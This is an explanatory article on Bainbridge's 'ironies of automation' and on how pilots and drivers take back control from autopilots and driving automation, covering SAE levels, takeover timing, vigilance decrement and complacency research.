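# Ironies of automation and the takeover problem in supervised driving and flying

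## What supervised automation is and what a takeover involves

In supervised automation, a system does the work while a person watches it, or stands ready, and steps in when it fails. Airline crews have worked this way with autopilots for decades. Many drivers now do so in cars that steer and control their own speed, as do some people with AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks after a person sets the goal. Handback is the moment when the automation returns control, either by signalling the person to take it or by disconnecting. In a takeover, the person resumes control, with or without such a signal. Discussions of why takeovers go wrong often start with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people to handle the rare, hard failures with less skill and attention.

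### In the cockpit

What passengers call "the autopilot" is several devices. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for manufacturers, defines them. The autopilot itself controls pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking) and yaw (nose left or right) through motors that move the control surfaces. Autothrust, which pilots also call the autothrottle, sets the engine power. The flight director only displays cues, which appear on the pilot's main display and show how to manoeuvre, and a pilot can follow them by hand. The flight management system holds the route as a string of waypoints and sends commands to the others.

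The functions can work separately, so a crew may lose one and keep another. The US airworthiness rule *Flight guidance system* (eCFR) requires a visual and audible warning to each pilot when the autopilot disconnects, but only a caution when the autothrust disconnects. In the FAA's vocabulary, a warning calls for immediate action, and a caution calls for immediate awareness followed by action. Each function also has modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and some mode changes happen without a pilot's command. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows the current modes. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes it as a crew's source for "who is doing what".

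Two pilots share the supervision. According to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the captain decides before each flight who will be the pilot flying, for the whole trip or for a part of it such as the landing, and the other becomes the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying manages the flight path and, according to the FAA, is always engaged in flying the aircraft, even when the autopilot has control. The pilot monitoring follows the state of the aircraft, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. One pilot can therefore take over from the other. In the FAA's example, the monitoring pilot calls out that the aircraft is too high on its approach. If two successive calls bring no response, that pilot announces that they have control and climbs away instead of landing.

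The FAA advises both pilots to mentally fly the aircraft while the autopilot flies it. In the same guidance, it acknowledges that people find it hard to keep watching for errors that rarely occur, and that pilots often do not notice when their own monitoring has slipped. Yet certification of an autopilot depends on pilots monitoring it and taking over successfully. The airworthiness rule in the eCFR forbids a flight guidance system from creating hazardous deviations in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, but assumes that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time".

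### On the road

The common vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from Level 0 to Level 5. *Automated Driving*, an early SAE summary of the scheme, separates the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who monitors the surroundings, and who acts as the fallback when the system reaches its limits.

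| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | driver | driver | driver |
| 1, driver assistance | driver and system | driver | driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | system | driver | driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | system | system | driver, on request |
| 4, high driving automation | system, within set limits | system | system |
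| 5, full driving automation | system, wherever a person could drive | system | system |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible for the driving. The SAE table of duties, which the law firm Simmons Wavelength reproduces in *Level of Driving Automation*, requires the driver to supervise the system, judge when it is appropriate to use it, and take over the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary. The system must give up control immediately when the driver wants it. These duties don't guarantee the driver any notice, and *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, states that the driver must always be ready to take control "with or without warning".

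At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, within set limits such as certain roads or speeds. The person behind the wheel becomes what SAE calls the fallback-ready user, who may stop watching the road but must take over when the car issues a request to intervene. SAE's early definition of that request says the driver should "promptly" begin or resume driving, but gives no number of seconds. SAE Update (2021), SAE's own magazine, listed the possibility of some automated fallback at Level 3 among that year's changes to the standard.

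The level numbers describe duties and are a poor guide to how well a system drives. A car that almost never makes a mistake is still at Level 2 if its driver has to watch. When a takeover begins, a Level 2 driver should already know what the traffic is doing, but a Level 3 driver may have spent the last half hour watching a film, as Level 3 allows, and have no idea. Researchers describe people as out of the loop when they have not been controlling a process and do not know its current state.

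### One takeover on a time line

A driver may be watching a film in a Level 3 car at 120 km/h on a motorway when roadworks that the system cannot handle close the lane ahead. The place where the automation can no longer cope is the system boundary. The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car would reach that boundary if it kept its speed and lane. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that experimenters commonly allow seven seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 233 metres.

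When the alarm sounds, the driver looks up from the film, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. During this time, and often after it, the driver is still working out which lane is closed, whether there is a lorry alongside and how fast the gap is shrinking. The takeover time is the interval from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate action, a turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. Suppose it lasts three seconds, close to the mean of 2.89 that the review lists for one experiment at this speed and budget. The car has then travelled 100 metres, and the driver has four seconds and 133 metres left to brake, merge and settle into the new lane. The driver has regained stable control only when the car is steady in that lane.

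Researchers use different endpoints when they measure takeover time. The international standard ISO 21959 defines it as the time from the request to the start of manual driving, but Liang and colleagues found that studies interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some take it to mean physical readiness, such as hands back on the wheel. Others wait for a conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. The review uses the conscious input, partly because two earlier studies had found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations. If so, the differences that matter arise later, while the driver is making sense of the road, and a study that times only the return of hands to the wheel will miss most of them.

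The time budget has to cover more than the takeover time. Liang and colleagues write it as a sum:

*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

In the motorway example, the seven-second budget is a three-second takeover time plus a four-second buffer. The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for a driver slower than the designer expected. The review calculated a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten studies, and concluded that a good buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. That ratio should be treated with some caution because, in eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tried, so the mean buffer partly reflects what they chose to test. A longer budget is also not always better, since a driver who gets a request long before any visible problem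 may take it for a false alarm.

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the person controls the vehicle after taking over, and it mostly concerns the period after the first action. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and the same review counted 38 indicators, from lateral acceleration to the driver's own sense of workload. One popular indicator is the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time, at any point in the takeover, in which two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. A longer minimum means a wider margin, but a driver can achieve it by braking violently, and researchers disagree over whether that counts as a good takeover. Response speed is no substitute, because drivers with a short time budget tend to take over quickly but overreact and control the vehicle poorly.

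### How control changes hands

The motorway example is a takeover by request, in which the automation keeps driving, perhaps slowing down, while the person gets ready. This is the only kind of transfer of control in which a designer has chosen how much time the person has to take over.

In an abrupt disconnection, the automation stops and the person has control immediately. An alarm may sound, but only at the handback, not before it. How long the person has to respond depends on the state in which the automation leaves the vehicle. Because a pilot must take manual control as soon as an autopilot disconnects, the FAA requires an alarm that sounds different from every other in the cockpit, and says it should continue until a pilot silences it or re-engages the autopilot. The rule also limits the jolt. Even in severe weather or after a fault, handling a disconnection must not require exceptional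 skill, alertness or strength. Under a principle the FAA calls "bark before bite", the crew should get an alert before a disconnection that is likely to cause a large jolt, for instance when the autopilot has been holding the aircraft against a steady force.

An aircraft that loses its autopilot in steady flight is normally in no danger. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* notes that airlines may dispatch many aircraft types with the autopilot out of service, and that a disconnection becomes an emergency when the crew fails to notice it. An unnoticed disconnection contributed to the crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 near Miami in December 1972.

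A silent failure is one in which the automation goes wrong without warning and without handing back control, and carries on until the person notices and steps in. FAA guidance separates faults by how easily a crew can feel them. A "hardover" moves the aircraft so markedly that pilots readily detect it, while a "slowover" moves it off its path so gradually that they may feel nothing until the deviation is large. Drivers face the same problem when a car drifts towards a barrier or does not slow for a stopped vehicle. Because the system makes no takeover request, takeover time is measured from the event or its first sign, and includes the time the person takes to notice that something is wrong.

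Drivers using Level 2 systems commonly take over without being asked. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They excluded unclear cases and those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the first action came before the system disengaged, so the disengagement time in a car's log is a poor marker of when a takeover starts. It is also a poor marker of when one ends. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead at disengagement, 78.5% had a smaller minimum time to collision in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. It is unclear from these recordings how many drivers were rescuing a failing system,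 since a cautious driver may step in when the car would have coped.

An airliner at cruising height usually has several kilometres of air beneath it and little traffic nearby, so its crew often has minutes to work out what is wrong. The driver of a car at motorway speed has only seconds, because the car covers about 33 metres every second in a lane a few metres wide.

### What each kind of evidence can show

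Laboratory monitoring tasks can isolate one ability, such as noticing a rare signal, but they are far simpler than flying or driving. Simulators let researchers stage the same emergency for every participant and vary one thing at a time, but nobody in them can get hurt, and participants may expect trouble more than commuters do. The setting may also affect takeover times. Liang and colleagues put the average at 1.14 seconds in cases that four manufacturers reported from real cars and 2.72 seconds across published experiments, though the manufacturers' drivers may also have been more alert. Test tracks use real cars, but the samples are small and the events are scripted. Recordings from public roads show what drivers do when no experimenter is directing them, but researchers cannot choose the events or easily learn why a driver acted, and severe crashes are too rare to provide much data. Accident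 investigators reconstruct single failures in great detail, but they cannot tell from these cases how often takeovers fail, because nobody investigates the successful ones.

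## Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) appeared in the engineering journal *Automatica*. She discussed process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where operators monitor a continuous process from a control room, and took further examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people expected. Engineers expected automation to make the operator matter less, but she argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator.

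Four years earlier, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States had shaken faith in systems that most people believed safe. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that investigators named operator errors among the causes, and that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems. Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reads the 1983 paper as explaining why removing operators would make things worse.

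### The tasks nobody could automate

A designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge objected that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. She could not give figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish data that were so hard to interpret.

Her other objection, which the rest of the argument depends on, is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person every task the designer could not think how to automate. For example, a plant may have automatic normal running and shutdown but manual start-up and manual handling of abnormal conditions. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

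Besides these, the operator has to watch that the automation is working. If it isn't, the operator takes over or calls someone more experienced.

### Taking over after a long spell of watching

Bainbridge's evidence on manual skill came from studies of operators moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators make few adjustments, and the process moves quickly and smoothly to the target. With inexperienced operators, it swings back and forth around the target. People lose physical skills they do not use, which is now called skill decay, and she thought that the fine judgement of when and how far to move a control suffers most. An expert who has spent years watching automation may therefore handle the process like a beginner.

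Lost skill causes further problems during a takeover. An expert acts on a forecast of what the process will do, which engineers call open-loop control, while someone out of practice makes a change and waits to see what happens. If the result looks wrong, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their adjustment was bad, and correcting it adds to their workload. The need for a takeover also suggests that something has already gone wrong, so the operator probably has to take unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average, but automation tends to leave them with less skill and a heavier load.

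Strauch found a close match in a cruise ship accident. The two senior officers had set the automatic navigation system for the wrong sea conditions. When the ship began to wander and alarms sounded, they widened the steering limits, which silenced the alarms and allowed larger turns. They then left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched the system off and steered by hand, and his corrections made each swing larger than the last until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were hurt. The case shows how a person can drive a system into oscillation after taking over, but it is weaker evidence for skill decay, because the mate did not know why the ship was turning and a well-practised officer might have struggled too.

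The operator also has to work out what is wrong, which requires knowing how the process behaves. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject you once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. She added that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

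Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. If so, a new automated system may look safer in its early years than it will once those operators retire. An experiment with experienced operators could miss the problem because it would measure the knowledge they brought with them.

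Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing at the moment of takeover. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage. It consists less of raw readings than of conclusions the operator has drawn from them, for instance that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that a valve must be open by then. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after a period of automatic running has only minimal information to act on, a condition now called being out of the loop. Practice cannot solve this problem, because the operator lacks information about the current state of the process and can get it only by taking time or by having a continuous part in the work.

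### Watching for what almost never happens

Bainbridge saw two problems with having the operator only watch and call a supervisor when something goes wrong. The supervisor's skill and knowledge will also fade without practice, and she doubted that the operator could keep watching effectively. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms must do it.

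Alarms can also fail, and someone has to notice when they do. Operators will not check automation effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. This habit is related to what researchers now call complacency, which means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. Some employers made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

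Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" went further than the evidence of the time. Three years earlier, Wiener and Curry had pointed out in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that vigilance research dealt mainly with simple perception, such as detecting a light. A pilot checking the fuel, by contrast, has to combine speed, distance and rate of consumption to find out whether the aircraft can reach its destination. Wiener and Curry left open whether people get worse at such complex monitoring over time, and if so, whether they stop noticing, stop thinking clearly or become less willing to report a fault.

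Even a perfectly alert operator would have difficulty checking an automatic controller that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. In some processes the correct values change from minute to minute, so the operator needs special training or displays to know whether the controller is working properly. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether a decision looked acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

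This objection is strongest when checking a machine's result takes as much expertise as producing it. A person who receives a computer's diagnosis, or its answer to a long calculation, may see no sign that it is wrong. The objection is weakest when people can see an error in time to correct it. A driver, for example, can see that a car is leaving its lane without reproducing its steering calculations.

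Bainbridge also described the job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility demands. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She saw the whole problem as a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task that only someone continuously in control of the process could do.

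### Her remedies and their conditions

Bainbridge's remedies depend largely on how quickly a failure develops and on whether the process can be stopped. She did not propose a return to manual control.

Bainbridge would have the automation shut the process down where that is simple and cheap, so that nobody has to take over. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and some plants are too complex or costly to shut down, so a person or the automation must stabilise them instead. Manual shutdown is practical if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

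Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within a few seconds, without warning, needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Her example was a pressurised water nuclear reactor. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

When a failure develops somewhat more slowly, operators may be able to "buy time" through actions they have practised until they need little thought. This works only if operators practise frequently on a realistic simulator and the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response takes more steps than a person can manage in the time, the automation should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

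A car on a motorway does not fit neatly into this scheme. It leaves the driver only seconds, like the reactor, but Bainbridge's rule for fast failures covered only those that come without warning, when even an up-to-date picture of the situation would not help the operator. A driver who is watching the road often gets a warning, such as brake lights ahead. Bainbridge's reasoning therefore allows a human backup in a Level 2 car as long as the driver is watching the road. A Level 3 driver who has been watching a film has no up-to-date picture, so a takeover request has to allow enough time to build one.

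She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an automatic controller might open a valve a little further each hour to make up for a leak, keeping the operator's reading normal until the valve is fully open. She wanted the automation to monitor for unusual control movements as well as out-of-range values. The FAA applies the same principle when it requires an unmistakable alarm for autopilot disconnection, but that alarm doesn't cover a slow drift beforehand.

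Adding alarms can create a new problem, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Wiener and Curry reported 188 warning and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the larger Boeing 747. They also described a crew who abandoned a take-off because of a false stall warning and ran off the end of the runway.

Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even though this gives up some of the efficiency the company bought it for. She also rejected adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

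To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found this laughable, they would have to provide simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

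Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get practice through their normal work, but those in a plant that almost never needs them get none, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Strauch explains that companies have little reason to make that investment because training costs money without bringing in revenue, and regulators often set only a minimum. The airline involved in a 2013 crash at San Francisco required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

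### Where the argument came from, and what others made of it

Wiener and Curry had already made many of these points about aviation. They wrote that engineers could by then automate most cockpit functions, so the question had become whether they should, and that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point. They complained that autopilots fail "gracefully", meaning so gently that crews may not notice. In one case the autopilot of a Boeing 707 disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet in a steep spiral before the crew recovered it.

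They also had early reports of skill decay. One training manager wrote that good first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 became inactive or complacent when they moved back to the older 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled their en route training time. These reports were instructors' impressions, not measurements, and the two researchers acknowledged that no investigation had yet cited lost flying proficiency as a contributing factor in an accident.

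Wiener and Curry made a distinction that the 1983 paper treats less clearly. A designer can automate control, so that the pilot monitors the computer, or automate monitoring, so that the computer monitors the pilot. The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain, is an example of automated monitoring. Wiener and Curry reported that crashes into terrain fell dramatically after the US Congress required the device in 1974, despite its frequent false alarms. Most of the ironies arise from automated control, so an engineer who wants to help people without putting them out of practice can automate monitoring instead.

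Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology. They found that reliability and speed had improved but the ironies remained. They added an irony from cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable because developers bypass company procedures. They acknowledged that published cases could not show how widespread the problems were.

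Strauch's review has the same limitation, since he matched the ironies to accidents that illustrated them. He expected the ironies to remain unresolved because no developer can promise a system free of anomalies, so the public and regulators will keep demanding a human in charge. He also noted that in 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were common in the United States, whereas when he wrote in 2017, the country's latest fatal commercial jet crash was the one at San Francisco in 2013. He attributed the improvement partly to more reliable hardware and software and partly to better training, procedures and oversight. Anyone who uses Bainbridge's paper as a case against automation has to explain this trend. It does not contradict Bainbridge, who argued that automation may expand the human operator's problems, not that it increases accidents.

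Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, made a more fundamental criticism of the remedies. They argued that human factors, the field that studies how people and technical systems work together, has treated variation in human behaviour as a defect and tried to control it with training, procedures, design and more automation. They also argued that systems work only because people adapt to what their designers did not foresee. In one study they cite, anaesthetists given a new monitor for heart operations had to go through an elaborate set-up before every procedure to get a usable display, which staff came to call the "normal" screen.

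Hollnagel and Dekker also thought that Bainbridge had not explicitly addressed what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take a person's place without unintended effects. She came close when she rejected lists that assign each task to whichever of human or machine does it better, on the ground that they leave out how the two work together. Hollnagel and Dekker support their case with examples, but they do not test whether operators with more freedom take over more successfully. Their criticism is strongest against remedies that standardise what people do, such as drilled responses and written procedures. It is weak against automatic shutdown or making failures obvious, because these do not restrict what operators do.

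### When a worse takeover still means less harm

Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of a changing situation, summarized much of Bainbridge's argument in what she calls the automation conundrum. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she says that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what matters and to be able to take over when needed. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) presents the same conundrum for cars, aircraft, cyber systems and robots. The conundrum describes what happens when operators have to take over, but the effect on safety also depends on how often they have to.

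A simple formula separates the two:

*harm rate = r × p × s*

Here *r* is how often, per hour of use, a situation arises that the automation cannot handle, *p* is the chance that the takeover then fails, and *s* is the average severity of a failed takeover. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

An older system meets such an event once in 100 hours, and its operators, who are alert and in practice, fail in 5% of takeovers. Failed takeovers then occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per hour, or one every 2,000 hours. A newer system meets such an event once in 1,000 hours, but its operators are less attentive and out of practice, and they fail 30% of the time. The rate is 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003 per hour, or one every 3,333 hours. The newer system's operators are six times as likely to fail when they have to take over, as Bainbridge would have feared, but failed takeovers are 40%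 less frequent.

The two systems break even when 0.001 × *p* = 0.0005, or *p* = 0.50, so the newer system produces more failed takeovers only if its operators fail more than half the time. More generally, if reliability improves by a factor of *k*, the harm stays the same when *p* also rises by a factor of *k*. Since *p* starts at 0.05 and cannot exceed 1, it can rise at most 20-fold. With *s* fixed, worse takeovers therefore cannot undo a reliability gain of more than 20-fold.

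That threshold is 1 divided by the original *p*. If operators of the older system failed in half their takeovers, any gain above twofold would be enough, but if they failed in only one of 100, the gain would have to exceed 100-fold to give the same guarantee. A modest improvement in reliability is most likely to backfire where people rarely failed at takeovers before.

Wiener and Curry had guessed at something similar. Operators of a very unreliable machine expect trouble and become adept at handling it, while operators of a very reliable one seldom have to step in. They suspected that intermediate reliability might be the most insidious, because the machine seems highly reliable and the operator is left unable to cope when it fails.

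The guarantee no longer holds if *s*, the harm from each failed takeover, can rise. In the example, the newer system loses its advantage once each failed takeover does two-thirds more harm than before. Even a 100-fold gain would be lost if every takeover failed and each failure did more than five times as much harm. The harm could plausibly rise because the cases a better system can't handle may be the harder ones, and a controller that compensates for a fault may hide it until little time is left. People who trust a system might also use it in more dangerous conditions, such as at higher speeds.

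The formula gives harm per hour, but people may use a more reliable system for more hours. Someone who used the older system for 1,000 hours a year would have 0.5 failed takeovers a year on average. If they used the newer one for 2,000 hours, they would have 0.6. Whether they were worse off would depend on how they had previously done the work in the other 1,000 hours. If they had done it by hand, with one similarly harmful accident every 2,500 hours, their old total would be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 a year, and the new arrangement would be safer despite the extra failed takeovers. If manual work produced such an accident only once every 10,000 hours, the old total would be 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the same as the new total. Doing all 2,000 hours by hand would then be safer than either arrangement, with 0.2 accidents a year.

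Comparisons of "the automated system" with "the human" often leave out part of this. A fair comparison is between the machine with its supervisor and a person who does the whole job and stays in practice. For a new system, the comparison should use the supervisor it will have in ten years, because *p* may rise as skills fade and newcomers replace people who once did the job by hand.

People also step in when nothing is wrong, and *r × p × s* has no term for that. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a fuller method, based on expected-value decision theory, for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the prior probability of failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. A driver who takes over needlessly and brakes hard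 in dense traffic can cause a crash, so a policy that encourages people to intervene more readily may reduce *p* and still add harm.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Bainbridge's 1983 paper reported no new experiment, but her reasons are specific enough to test. Most of them concern *p*, the chance that a takeover fails. The table restates them as predictions that can be checked in plants, cockpits and cars, and gives a result that would count against each one.

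| Her reason | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot watch for rare events for long | Detection of rare faults falls within about half an hour, even among motivated people | Observers do as well after an hour as in the first minutes |
| People stop checking what has long worked | The longer a system has run without error, the more of its failures people miss | A system's record makes no difference to detection |
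| The picture of the current state takes time to build | People who were watching or resting take over worse than people already in control, and improve with more time | A few seconds' notice is enough to close the gap |
| Manual skill fades without use | People who rarely control by hand are rougher and less well timed, and practice restores their skill | Recent practice does not predict performance |
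| Knowledge needs use and feedback | Newcomers who never did the manual job diagnose unfamiliar faults worse than veterans | Classroom training produces equally good diagnosis |
| Automation can hide a developing fault | Takeovers after silent failures come later and go worse than takeovers after a clear alarm | People notice both kinds equally early |
| Nobody can check a better decision-maker in real time | Reviewers accept plausible errors and reject some correct but surprising answers | Reviewers catch errors as well as people who do the task themselves |

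The last row also applies to software that does intellectual work. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings are still relevant to AI, and adds five ironies, including how hard it is for people to understand an AI system and to see its limitations.

A single bad takeover cannot show which of these causes was responsible. A pilot may fumble because their handling skills are rusty, because the aircraft's state is unclear, or because their attention had wandered and the alarm startled them. Researchers can separate the causes by, for example, giving practised people very little time or unpractised people plenty of it. An operator who recovers well with an extra minute was probably short of information, and would benefit more from an earlier warning than from extra simulator hours.

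## Laboratory tests of whether people can watch reliable machines

The vigilance experiments behind Bainbridge's half-hour claim began with the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators' attention faded during a watch and asked him to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, military personnel watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

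Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Other researchers have seen the same decline so often that Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed. Mackworth's observers got worse but did not stop detecting signals.

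### Missing a signal or hesitating to report it

A person can miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they are unsure and decide not to report it. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the 1960s, separates these causes by counting false alarms as well as hits:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

*H* is the proportion of signals the person reports, *F* is the proportion of non-signals they wrongly report, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person tells signals from non-signals. Criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they want before reporting a signal.

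Suppose an observer starts a watch with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a *d′* of 2.49 and a *c* of 0.40. An hour later the observer has 60% hits and 1.3% false alarms. *d′* is still about 2.49, but *c* has risen to 0.99. The observer can distinguish signals from noise as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, *d′* would have fallen to 1.90, a loss of sensitivity.

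Early experiments disagreed about which of these happens. Klein and Feltmate describe two from 1963, one in which Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but stayed equally sensitive, and another in which Jane Mackworth and a colleague, whose observers had to respond far more often, found that sensitivity fell. The question is hard to settle because observers in many vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms. In the example, 200 non-signals would produce ten false alarms at the start and two or three at the end, too few for a firm estimate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, conclude that the commonly used tasks do not let researchers calculate the two measures reliably.

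Observers may also look away or daydream. They then report nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall, and the results look like greater caution combined with lower sensitivity. The remedy depends on the explanation, because feedback may help an overcautious observer, but someone who has stopped looking needs a reason to look again.

The psychologist Peter Hancock went further in 2013 and argued that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. In his view, the experimenter imposes a dull task on somebody who did not choose it, then mistakes the person's growing disengagement for a limit on human attention. The effect of a telephone call in Mackworth's experiments fits this account, as does research on what makes the decrement larger or smaller. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* cites a long line of work in which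 the demands of the task affect how likely the decline is, when it starts and how large it becomes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who trace much of the decline to motivation and effort, which make people more cautious.

Hancock's argument is a good reason not to treat half an hour as a biological limit. It gives less reason to expect supervisors of automation to do better, because their task is often just as dull and usually imposed by someone else. Researchers have seen the decrement in people watching for intrusions into computer networks, running partly automated trains and monitoring industrial processes. But if Hancock is right, designers can reduce it by changing the job, for example by keeping operators continuously involved in the work, as Bainbridge suggested.

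### Complacency under a steady machine

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested people who, unlike Mackworth's observers, had other work to do and a machine to rely on. Forty participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

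When other tasks competed for their attention, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than people using the one with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently with either routine.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency. It may not be complacency in the strict sense, because a person with two other tasks has to ration attention and may be right to look less often at the automated one. To show that people looked too seldom, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked. The result also differs slightly from Bainbridge's claim, which concerns machines that have worked well for a long time. The constant routine sometimes performed poorly throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of a machine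 that behaves consistently, not necessarily one that rarely fails.

### Watching a program decide

Someone who looks at the right display may still not understand the situation well enough to take over. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules, and varied how much of the deciding the program did. When the program failed, the students who understood the situation less well were slower to make decisions themselves.

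Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Someone watching a program choose a route does not have to use the information on the display, as someone choosing the route would. Reported workload did not change consistently with the level of automation, so tiredness or overload is an unlikely explanation. The researchers thought an intermediate level of automation would best preserve people's awareness and ability to take over.

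### The lumberjack effect

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments of this kind. The result is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. More automation should improve performance while it works and make performance worse when it fails.

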